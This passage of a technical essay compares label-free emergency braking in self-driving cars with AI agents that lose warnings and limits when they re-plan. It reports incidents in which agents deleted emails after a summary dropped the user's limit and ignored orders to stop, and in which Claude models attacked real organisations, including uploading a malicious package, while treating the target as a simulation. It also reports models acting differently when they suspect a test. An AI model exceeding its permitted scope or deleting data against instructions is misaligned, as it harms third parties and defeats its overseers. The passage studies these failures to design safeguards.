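The tracker uses only motion when w is 0 and only labels when w is 1. In a simulation of six targets flying in close formation, with a classifier that was right 85 per cent of the time, the best value was 0.7. Positions were of limited use because the targets were so close together. A much lower weight would suit a lone pedestrian on a wide road. A tracker could keep the weight low and raise it only when two objects are close enough to confuse.

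One object can also produce two detections. Fischer and colleagues point out that most detectors remove duplicates only within each label, so the same person may appear once as a pedestrian and once as a bicycle. Their tracker removes duplicates across labels before matching, which prevents a second track from forming. For a person pushing a bicycle, however, both detections may be right, and removing one can discard the evidence that a pedestrian is there. Merging the two into one track and giving both labels some probability would keep that evidence.

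## Braking for an object without knowing what it is

A track with uncertain labels still depends on a detector to report the object and a predictor to give enough weight to the object's movement. As a safeguard, a car can run a second, simpler layer of software that brakes for anything solid about to be in its way. This layer is class-agnostic, meaning it doesn't use the object's label, so a change of label can't make it discard earlier measurements.

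### Recording filled space

An occupancy grid divides the ground around the car into small squares, called cells, and stores the probability that something fills each one. Its main inputs are lidar points and the car's own position. A laser pulse that bounces back from a cell is evidence that the cell is filled, and a pulse that passes through it and hits something further away is evidence that it is empty. The software combines the evidence with Bayes' rule, as it can for labels, this time by multiplying odds:

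new odds = old odds × P(reading | filled) / P(reading | empty)

Suppose a pulse is seven times as likely to bounce back from a filled cell as from an empty one. A cell that starts at even odds is then 88 per cent likely to be filled after one pulse bounces back and 98 per cent after two. A person, a pushed bicycle and a fallen ladder all fill cells, so the software can detect them without recognising what they are.

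The grid fails when too few pulses reach an object, as can happen if the object is low or far away. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a braking layer that uses a related method, grouping lidar points into obstacles by their geometry. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the grouping method. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the layer can guarantee to detect a box half a metre high only within 30 metres. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from at most 15.5 metres per second (35 mph), even if it reacts instantly. The guarantee therefore comes with a speed limit.

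A grid can also store evidence for too long. If a cell has produced ten returns in ten scans, it takes ten clear scans to return to even odds. At ten scans a second, that cell would still look filled for up to a second after the object had left. Designers prevent this by capping how certain a cell can become or by letting old evidence fade.

### Why a still grid is not enough

In Tempe, 4.7 seconds before impact, a grid of the road would have shown a small group of filled cells about 6.5 metres to the left of the SUV's path, with empty road ahead. An abandoned bicycle would have filled the same cells. A planner that only avoids filled cells would not have braked before the group reached the SUV's lane, about 1.5 seconds before impact. Uber's software handled objects labelled "other" in almost the same way.

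A label-free layer therefore needs its own memory of movement. A dynamic occupancy grid provides one by giving each cell a velocity as well as a probability of being occupied. The grid used in *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (Asghar, Rummelhard and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes cells occupied by stationary objects from those occupied by moving ones, and has a category for space the sensors can't observe.

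Their grid estimates velocity partly with particles. Each particle is a guess that something at a certain point is moving at a certain velocity. The software moves every particle along between scans, keeps and copies the ones that land on newly filled cells, and drops the rest. After several scans, most surviving particles have roughly the object's real velocity. The grid assigns this velocity to the filled space, not to a named object, so no label rule can reset it.

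These velocity estimates also have weaknesses. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second takes about 0.16 seconds to cross a cell 25 centimetres wide, so the filled cells may not change between two scans. The side of a long bus fills the same middle cells in scan after scan, so it can look stationary while the bus drives past. If a van hides the object, no new returns confirm the particles, and the system gradually loses its record of the object's movement.

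Asghar and colleagues combined the grid with a camera-based map of vehicles and trained a network to predict both up to 2.5 seconds ahead. They compared it with older video-prediction networks on nuScenes and on Woven Planet, another public collection of driving data. The table gives the nuScenes results. The first score is the share of the space filled by moving vehicles that the network correctly predicted as filled. The second measures how much the predicted and actual space overlapped for all vehicles. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

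| Network | Space of moving vehicles predicted | Overlap for all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| PredNet | 0.177 | 0.440 |
| PredRNN | 0.444 | 0.397 |
| PredRNN, with velocities | 0.423 | 0.415 |
| Asghar and colleagues | 0.541 | 0.365 |

The new network detected more of the movement but marked too much space as occupied. A braking layer that used it would miss fewer hazards but brake needlessly more often.

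The system did less well with pedestrians. It had no label for them, so it relied on its label-free part to detect them. Pedestrians fill few cells and move slowly, so the network missed some of them, and others soon vanished from its predicted grid. They lasted longer in a second forecast, which moved the currently filled cells at their predicted velocities. The grid was also too small for a fast road. It covered 60 by 60 metres with the car in the middle, and a car at 45 mph covers the 30 metres ahead in 1.5 seconds.

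Occupancy can improve planning as well as prediction. *Risk-Aware Occupancy for Safety-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gave GenAD, a learned driving system, an occupancy grid that includes risk. The collision rate fell by 35.0 per cent under one standard scoring method and by 52.9 per cent under another. Both methods check planned paths against recorded traffic, which can't react to the car, so the size of the benefit on a real road is uncertain.

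### Time to collision

Once the layer has a position and a velocity, it can calculate the time to collision:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

This works for an object straight ahead. For an object crossing the road, the layer also has to check whether it and the car will be in the same place at the same time. It calculates when the object will enter and leave the car's strip of road:

time of entry = distance to the near edge / sideways speed

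time of exit = distance to the far edge / sideways speed

At 4.7 seconds before impact in Tempe, the pedestrian was about 6.5 metres from the near edge of a strip 2 metres wide. At 1.6 metres per second, she would enter it after 4.1 seconds and leave it after 5.3. The SUV would arrive after 4.7 seconds, while she was still in the strip, so the layer would predict a collision.

The time-to-collision calculation assumes that the car and the object both keep their present velocity. It gives a false alarm for someone who walks up to the kerb and stops, and no warning for someone standing there who is about to step out. It also fails when one car follows another 5 metres behind at the same speed. The closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite, although the rear car would hit the front car if the front car braked hard.

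### Distance rules

A distance rule covers this case by replacing the forecast with limits on how sharply each vehicle can brake or accelerate. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives the minimum distance to a vehicle ahead as:

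d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car, u is the speed of the front car and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car can accelerate at up to a during its response time and then brakes at b or more. The front car can brake at up to B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

The formula includes acceleration because the rear car may still be speeding up when the danger begins. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, explains that the rear car may behave in any way during the response time, so the formula has to cover the worst case.

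A car travelling at 20.1 metres per second (45 mph), with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, needs a gap of 41 metres behind a vehicle moving at the same speed and 66 metres behind a stationary object. Time to collision gives no warning when the two vehicles' speeds are equal.

The calculated distance is accurate only if the assumed limits are. If a wet road reduces b from 4 to 2, the required distance to a stationary object rises from 66 to 122 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) identifies another case where the formula doesn't apply. If the rear car is still faster after its response time but can brake harder than the front one, the gap is smallest while both are moving. The cars can then collide before they stop, even though their calculated stopping positions are safely apart.

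*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that worst-case rules remove the need to estimate other road users' intentions. Such rules would suit an object with no label, but they still need limits on how the object can move, and sensible limits depend on what the object is. Suppose anything standing beside the road might accelerate towards the car's path at 1 metre per second squared. In the 3.3 seconds the car takes to cover 66 metres, the object could move 5.4 metres. The car would have to slow for every bin, post and waiting pedestrian within about 5 metres of its path.

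Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid driving so defensive that it confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. *Don't double it* (2026), a study of hidden road users, similarly warns that planning for the highest possible risk can cause deadlocks in dense traffic and make the car unpredictable. For a crossing pedestrian, measured movement is more useful than a worst-case assumption, provided the layer has had time to measure it.

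### The Tempe crossing without labels

The following simplified calculation, which is not part of the NTSB's findings, estimates how early a system that knew only an object's position and speed could have reacted in Tempe. It starts from the lidar's first detection, 5.2 seconds before impact. It assumes ten scans a second, a typical error of 20 centimetres in each measured position, a pedestrian walking steadily at 1.6 metres per second and an SUV travelling at a constant 45 mph. The third column gives the chance that the pedestrian will be in the SUV's path when it arrives, assuming the speed estimate is correct on average.

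| Time before impact | Error in her estimated speed | Chance that she will be in the SUV's path | Deceleration needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | 1.4 m/s | 11% | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.7 s | 0.48 m/s | 33% | 2.1 m/s² |
| 4.2 s | 0.19 m/s | 73% | 2.4 m/s² |
| 3.7 s | 0.11 m/s | 96% | 2.7 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | – | Already partly in its lane | 6.7 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | – | Already fully in its path | 8.4 m/s² |

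After half a second of lidar history, it would be nearly certain that something was moving towards the SUV's lane, because the estimated speed was more than three times its error. Whether the paths would meet was less certain. The chance at that moment was 33 per cent with position errors of 20 centimetres, and would be 91 per cent with errors of 5 centimetres.

Even a one-in-three chance of hitting something solid is reason enough to slow down gently. The SUV was then about 94 metres away, and steady braking at 2.1 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. Waiting another half-second for better evidence would have raised the required braking only to 2.4. Waiting until she was partly in the lane would have raised it to 6.7, just below Uber's limit of 7, and the brakes would have had to reach that strength at once.

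A real system might have needed longer. The SUV was about 104 metres away at the first lidar detection, and the NTSB gives the lidar's range only as over 100 metres, so the lidar may have received few returns from her, and their measured positions may have been inaccurate. The system also has to subtract the SUV's own movement. At 94 metres, an error of a tenth of a degree in the SUV's heading shifts an object sideways by 16 centimetres. If the heading estimate drifted by that much every second, it would add a false sideways speed of 0.16 metres per second. The table shows that even if such problems had delayed braking by a full second after the 4.7-second mark, the deceleration needed would still have been less than 3 metres per second squared.

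### The braking system that Uber switched off

The SUV already had a second braking system, Volvo's City Safety, which used a radar and a camera. In simulations that Volvo ran after the crash, it avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations, with the simulated driver taking no action. According to the NTSB, the simulated system detected her on a collision course at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.1 seconds later.

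Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars for insurers, re-enacted the crossing on a closed track, using the same model of Volvo at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. It ran the test in the dark, according to the news report *Fatal Uber self-driving crash would have been avoided* (2018). The NTSB reports that the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. In a separate test by Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided an adult crossing the road at car speeds of up to 60 km/h (37 mph).

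The track tests matter more than the simulation, which assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulation also assumed that the system would work slightly above its stated range. The NTSB gives 43 mph as the top speed for the system's pedestrian and cyclist functions, and the SUV was going faster than that until about a second before impact.

These tests support redundancy, because a second system with its own sensors and software could respond to a person the first had misjudged. They are not evidence for ignoring labels, since City Safety could recognise pedestrians, cyclists and large animals.

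Uber had switched off Volvo's City Safety braking during automated driving for two reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. City Safety then stayed on during automated driving.

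### A braking layer that uses only geometry

The layer that Bansal and colleagues describe comes closer to a test of braking without labels. It uses lidar geometry to check whether an obstacle exists, and ignores what type it is. An earlier version, *Perception Simplex* (2022), ran on top of Apollo 5.0, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. When it found an obstacle that Apollo had missed and that the car might hit, it took over and suspended the journey until the fault had cleared.

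The 2026 version adds information about lanes. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away. Bansal and colleagues tested both versions in a driving simulator, together with a learned driving system called TransFuser++. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the learned system's controls on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle in place. They ran each setting ten times.

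| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 | 10 |
| With the earlier braking layer | 0 | 1 |
| With lane information added | 0 | 7 |

The earlier layer prevented every collision, but in nine runs out of ten it stopped for an obstacle that was not in the way. Lane information removed most of those stops. With it, the car finished in 15.1 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned driver alone, because releasing the accelerator slowed it down. In a separate simulator, the layer passed the obstacle's position to a planner that could sometimes change lanes early enough, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping in its lane.

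The safety guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car. Bansal and colleagues call crossing road users an open problem, so their results don't show that the layer would have stopped for a pedestrian like the one in Tempe. The rule for the next lane might still have helped. She entered the lane next to the SUV's 3.9 seconds before impact. If the layer had detected her at that distance, it would have released the accelerator even while treating her as stationary, though coasting alone would have slowed the SUV only slightly.

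Driving companies publish too little about their label-free braking and independent checks to compare how well they perform. Cruise's car braked for "occupied space" in October 2023 because, as Koopman recounts, its software treated an unidentified obstacle as a possible vulnerable road user. Waymo's path-checking layer and Mobileye's RSS also suggest that companies take independent checks seriously.

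### Shared sensors and shared faults

A second layer helps most when its failures are unrelated to those of the first. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving. They calculate that demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software. They propose instead that at least two independent subsystems detect each object, so that on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough for validation.

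When two subsystems fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their separate probabilities. If each misses a dangerous object in one hour out of 30,000, both miss it in about one hour out of a billion. But suppose that 1 per cent of the failures have a common cause, such as a dirty lidar or a person in dark clothes at the edge of its range. Both subsystems then fail about once in 3 million hours, roughly 300 times as often as if all their failures were independent.

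In Bansal and colleagues' analysis, the braking layer must not use any output that the main detector also depends on, because a fault in a shared processing step could pass through both layers and reach the planner. The braking layer can use lane markings, because the obstacle detector doesn't use them.

The proof by Bansal and colleagues assumes that the sensors work and that the lane estimates are correct, which may not hold in practice. TransFuser++ finds lanes and obstacles with one network, from the same camera and lidar data, so poor data could spoil both outputs even if neither depends on the other. The braking layer might then place an obstacle in the wrong lane and release the accelerator when it should brake. Volvo's system was better separated from Uber's because it had its own sensors, but the radars could still interfere with each other.

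### Bags, steam and missing intentions

The most common objection to braking without labels is that the car may also brake for harmless things. A plastic bag, steam from a manhole or spray from a lorry can return lidar pulses, and a layer that uses only geometry can't tell them from a solid obstacle.

Some checks for whether to brake don't need a label. Steam and spray change shape from scan to scan, and radar largely passes through them. Waiting for a few consecutive scans before braking hard also helps. These checks can fail, because a light bag can keep its shape as it drifts across the road, and a pedestrian returns a much weaker radar signal than a car.

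Another approach is to train the software to recognise that an object is unlike anything in its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this within a three-dimensional occupancy grid. The system scored 65.5 per cent on a common measure of how well a detector ranks unknown objects above known ones, where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking 100. On a stricter measure, which penalises false alarms more heavily when unknown objects are rare, it scored 31.8 per cent within a radius of 1.2 metres. A detector with these scores could justify extra caution but is far too unreliable to trigger hard braking. Unknown objects also aren't necessarily harmless, so even a perfect detector of them couldn't tell a bag from a fallen child.

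The opposite objection is that a label-free layer misses some reasons to slow down. It can't distinguish a person waiting at a crosswalk from a litter bin, so the car needs a label, or an equivalent such as a recognised posture, to slow down in advance. The label-free layer therefore works best as a minimum, which the label-based predictor can raise, with the planner following whichever layer calls for more braking. In Tempe, a label-free layer would have called for braking while the label-based predictor predicted that the pedestrian would stay in the next lane.

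### When a label may lower caution

A planner that takes the stronger of two braking requests still brakes for false alarms, so a label such as "plastic bag" needs to be able to reduce the braking. A single frame with that label shouldn't be enough, because labels change too easily. One possible rule is to treat every object as solid at first, slow gently if its path meets the car's, and accept a harmless label only after it has lasted a full second.

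If a car travelling at 45 mph first detects the object 80 metres ahead, slowing at 2 metres per second squared for one second takes only 4.5 mph off its speed. If the label "plastic bag" holds, the car speeds up again. If the label changes to "unknown", the car has 61 metres left and can stop by braking at 2.7 metres per second squared. When the object first appears 30 metres ahead, the car can't wait a second before braking hard, so the designer has to accept either some hard braking for bags or some risk of hitting a solid object.

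Duration alone is a weak test, because two wrong labels in Tempe each lasted long enough to pass it. The rule therefore also has to compare the label with the object's measured movement. An object labelled a bicycle and expected to follow its lane fails this comparison if it moves sideways at 1.6 metres per second, however long the label has lasted. A single reading that contradicts a harmless label should restore full caution at once.

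If the label comes from the same detector that the braking layer is meant to check, one mistake can make both fail. To limit the damage, a designer can let the label alone reduce hard braking to gentle slowing, but require a second sensor to agree before the car ignores the object. In either case, the label changes only the car's response. The braking layer keeps measuring the object's position and speed, so if an object labeled a bag turns out to be a person, the layer already has a record of their movement.

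## Software agents that re-plan after reclassifying a situation

A software agent can lose its history when it relabels its situation, even though it has no moving objects to track. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a task in many steps. It reads an instruction, takes an action such as running a command or opening a file, reads the result and plans again. Its plans depend partly on how it describes its situation, for example as a routine cleanup, a test environment or a job that the user has approved. When that description changes, the agent may write a new plan that leaves out earlier warnings, limits and failed attempts.

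### How close the parallel is

The agent's view of its situation corresponds to the label a car's perception system gives an object, and its task record (what it retains about the task) corresponds to the object's track. Researchers have measured some parts of this parallel, but others are only an analogy.

| In the car | In the agent | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Label | View of the situation | Changing it can change what the agent does |
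| Track | Task record: instructions, warnings, observations and actions taken | Nothing directly; this is an analogy |
| Tracker loses the history | A summary leaves out part of the record | Agents often break limits that a summary omitted |
| Predictor disregards the history | The record is intact, but the new plan gives part of it no weight | Agents break limits and dismiss evidence that they can still read |
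| A new label triggers the reset | A new view of the situation triggers the loss | No direct measurement |

The last row matters most for the comparison with Tempe. None of the experiments below changed an agent's label for a situation halfway through a task and then counted the earlier warnings that remained in the new plan.

Agents built on language models differ from Uber's software in two ways. Uber's software followed a fixed rule about tracking history, whereas a language model writes each plan from all the text it has, so an earlier warning can affect the plan a lot, a little or not at all. Second, an object's past positions stay true under any label, but part of an agent's record should lapse. Permission to delete files in a test environment, for example, no longer applies once the agent reclassifies the environment as live. After a change of label, an agent should therefore keep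 its observations and limits but check its permissions again.

### A live database relabelled as a test copy

Suppose a company tells an agent to free 150 gigabytes on a database server and to ask before deleting anything that customers use.

| Time | What the agent does or finds | Its label for the database |
|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | Finds a 180 GB database named "orders_copy" | Unknown |
| 09:10 | Sees 40 open connections and an order written 3 seconds ago | Live |
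| 09:20 | Tries to move the database to another disk, which is too small | Live |
| 10:15 | Has freed 20 GB by deleting old logs | Live |
| 10:20 | Finds a year-old note: "orders_copy: test data" | Test copy |
| 10:25 | Writes a new plan: delete the test copy | Test copy |

The note is much older and weaker evidence than the open connections. The agent can still end up with the plan at 10:25 in two ways.

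In the first case, the conversation has grown too long and the software replaces it with a summary: "Freeing disk space, 20 GB done. orders_copy is a 180 GB test copy. Delete it next." The summary omits the connections, the recent order and the user's limit, so the agent has nothing to weigh against the new label. In the second case, the agent still has all the earlier text but now explains the 40 connections as simulated customers in a test.

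With a lasting task record, the agent would have these entries in front of it when it re-planned:

| Entry | Source | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before deleting anything that customers use | User | 09:00 today |
| 40 open connections, last order 3 seconds old | Database server | 09:10 today |
| Move failed, other disk too small | Result of the agent's command | 09:20 today |
| "orders_copy: test data" | Unsigned note | Last year |

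The second and fourth entries conflict, so the agent checks the connections again. It finds 38, which means customers probably still use the database, regardless of its label in the note. The agent tells the user that it has freed only 20 gigabytes and asks what to do. It has changed the database's label but kept its earlier observations, as a tracker does when it revises an object's type and keeps the object's recorded positions.

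### Limits that disappear in a summary

A language model can read only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. When a long task approaches that limit, the agent's software usually asks a model to summarise the work so far and replaces the earlier text with the summary. This is called context compaction, but it often happens well before the window is full. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommends compaction at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some work and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the shortened text alone.

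*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what happens when a rule goes missing. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company or on deleting anything from a live database. The agent then did some harmless work and received a request that would break the rule. The experiment covered seven models and nine tasks, with three runs of each.

| What the agent could read | Sessions in which it broke the rule |
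|---|---|
| The full conversation, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of the conversation | 30% |
| The summary, with the rule added back word for word | 0% |
| A conversation that never contained the rule | 47% |

The average covers large differences between models. After a summary, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59 per cent of sessions, and GLM-5.1 broke it in none. GLM-5.1 kept to the rule because of its summaries. In a separate test on five company rules, it broke them in 7 per cent of runs when working from its own summary and in 53 per cent when working from one by DeepSeek.

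Chen also gave GLM-5.1 a summary with the rule deliberately removed, and the model broke the rule 60 per cent of the time. When Chen restored the rule to the same summary, violations returned to zero. This is good evidence that the missing text, not the length of the conversation, caused the violations. The 30 per cent figure is less general because Chen kept the summaries short. In a test of different lengths, violations rose from 7 per cent with a 300-word limit to 28 per cent with a 15-word limit.

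Losing a rule did the most damage when the rule was specific to one company. Violations of such rules rose by 50 percentage points after a summary, compared with 6 for general safety norms, which models often follow without instruction. The rise was 14 points for deleting production data. Models' built-in caution may not help in the database example, because it depends on the agent recognising that the database is in production.

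Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked for the same loss in much longer tasks. Their agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't derive the new program from the old one or wrap it. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary instructions explicitly called for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

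These losses compound, because each summary draws on the one before and nothing restores a missing rule. About 36 per cent of the rules were left after ten summaries, whereas only 3 per cent would have been left if every summary had independently dropped 31 per cent of the remaining rules, as the first one did. The difference is probably because some models preserve rules much better than others.

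Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a summary. The summaries dropped 19 per cent of these instructions, or 24.5 per cent when a different model judged them. They lost 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can rediscover what it was building by reading its files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation.

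For the same reason, ordinary performance scores don't reveal the loss. Among the models that regularly needed summaries, the two with the largest context windows scored nearly the same however often the software summarised. However, Salle and colleagues caution against blaming lost rules for everything. In their runs, the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first summary.

### The deleted emails

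In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, reported losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent she had connected to her email (reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. This had worked on a small trial inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

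Summer Yue sent an OpenClaw agent three messages in three minutes telling it to stop, but it continued. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails, which she reportedly ended by terminating the agent on its host computer. Çıtak (2026) reports in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

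The explanation comes from Yue, and none of these accounts reproduces the summary. A lost instruction explains why the deletions began, but not why they continued after new orders to stop.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent based on gpt-oss-120b an inbox and nearly the same instruction, let the conversation grow to 100,000 tokens, summarised it and then sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

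Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary left out the user's limit (37 per cent) and in 2 of the other 25, whose summary kept it (8 per cent). When the researchers restated the limit in the first message after the summary, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so losing the text was the main cause but not the only one.

One of the summaries comes close to a label change. The user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. This new description left out the user's limit on what the agent could do.

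### Evidence that remains but carries no weight

An agent can also disregard a rule it can still read. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a long fault-finding task and eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as quoting an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. The software never removed the rules, but in some runs it added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of other tools.

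In those runs, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73 per cent of the time at the fifth turn and 33 per cent at the sixteenth. It included the required items every time, so a supervisor who checked only for the incident number would have found nothing wrong. Three of the four models that Gamage examined rule by rule had the same weakness, and the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules. Formatting rules are easy to count but trivial, and Gamage did not test whether compliance with important prohibitions declines at the same rate. No label changed in this experiment either, so it shows only that keeping the text of a rule does not ensure that a model will follow it.

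Four real incidents show how a label can affect the way an agent treats evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of these cases, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to retrieve a piece of secret text from a fictional target. Each was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

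In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. When security scanners installed the package, the model treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

Anthropic then gave separate copies of the same model each result from the run, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in 1 per cent of its actions. In 72 per cent, it had described the results as part of the simulation, and in the rest it had not addressed whether the system was real. The evidence was available throughout, and the model could interpret it correctly in isolation, but it rarely did so while following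 its existing plan.

To measure how quickly an instruction loses its effect, Anthropic also replayed the run from points near harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Although the reminder was never deleted, the model stopped less often as more steps followed it. It stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55 per cent after one further step, and 40 per cent after three.

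### How a label changes conduct

Another of the four incidents provides the clearest evidence that a situation label can govern an agent's actions. An unreleased research model had classified its environment as a sealed replica of the internet and attacked unrelated organisations' systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic replayed the next ten actions many times, starting the model's reasoning with a different statement each time.

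| Statement placed in the model's reasoning | Replays in which it backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| A neutral statement | 14% |
| The situation is real | 100% |
| The internet is simulated | 0% |

The earlier record was the same in every row, so the model's actions depended on a single statement of the label. But these statements were stronger than ordinary evidence because they appeared as the model's own conclusion. With Mythos 5, Anthropic instead made the results look more real, for example by adding genuine security certificates. At one decision point, this raised the share of replays in which the model noted that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still went outside its permitted area in about 45 per cent of replays, as often as before. It gave up its original plan only after reading an explicit statement that the system was live, and even then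 it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it classed the target as authorised. The company had almost the same name as the model's fictional target, and the model wrote that the website was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Adding a domain registration record that showed the business was years old barely reduced the share of replays in which the model continued to act against the company, from 69 to 67 per cent. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23 per cent, nearly all of it only reading data, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. A safeguard that checked only whether the agent regarded its target as real would have missed this case.

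The plan may also determine the label. Anthropic first reported that the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation, acknowledging that it had relied too much on what the models wrote, and now considers their reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the task continue. To the extent that this is right, correcting the label won't reliably correct the plan, which would explain why Mythos 5 went ahead in so many replays after noting that its target might be real.

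The label "test" doesn't always make conduct worse. Anthropic has also studied models in invented scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. According to a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic withheld full results from one such set for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests. The financial site Upstox reported that Claude Opus 4.6 generally became more compliant when it suspected a test, an effect Anthropic called moderate. In those scenarios, "test" may have implied that someone was watching, whereas in the cybersecurity exercises it implied that nobody could get hurt.

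### Holding on to the first label

Mythos 5 also illustrates the opposite of a history reset. Its instructions described a simulation, which was true of its initial target. It kept the "simulation" label for more than 1,800 actions after it reached the real internet. Cruise's software made a similar mistake with the articulated bus when it kept relying on an old estimate that newer measurements contradicted.

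Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model decided to upload the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15 per cent. It fell almost to zero after the first summary of the conversation and rose to about 40 per cent after the second. The cause of these changes is uncertain because this was one run with only two summaries, but the rise suggests that a summary can weaken an established label as well as remove a warning.

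More deliberation did not solve the problem. The research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether its internet was real. Separate copies of the model classified 66 per cent of the evidence it collected as signs of a real system, while the model had classified only 31 per cent that way. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model again classified the situation as a simulation three times out of four.

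Newer models do better, but not well enough. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent.

Giving all early text more weight to keep instructions from being lost would make this second failure worse. An instruction such as "Ask before deleting" should last until the user withdraws it, but "This is a simulation" is an assumption, even when the operator states it, and the agent should be able to revise it at any time.

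### Storing limits outside the summary

The simplest remedy for a lossy summary is to store the user's limits separately and add them back unchanged each time. Chen's version took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. The agents completed 99 per cent of permitted actions, compared with 90 per cent when the rule appeared only in the conversation, so the remedy did not make them too cautious.

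Chen's method needs a rule that the software can quote. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to find such rules automatically, by reading every user message and copying any limits into a separate list. Across three kinds of conversation, the list retained 90 to 95 per cent of the limits, while the summaries retained 1 to 12 per cent. The agent followed the limits in 93 to 96 per cent of its choices with the list and in about 54 per cent without it, which is little better than guessing because each choice had only two options.

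In the database example, this would preserve half of what the agent needs. The list would contain "ask before deleting anything that customers use", because a user wrote it, but not the 40 open connections, which came from the server. An agent that believed it was deleting a test copy could read that instruction and conclude that it didn't apply.

Saving the entire conversation to a file is a more complete solution in principle, but the agent will only check the file if it suspects that something is missing. Salle and colleagues found that saving the conversation did not improve task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one set of tasks fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They did not report whether it helped agents obey their rules.

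The software should repeat the relevant stored limits to the agent immediately before a risky action as well as after each summary, because Anthropic's reminder lost more than half its effect within three steps.

### Keeping evidence with its source

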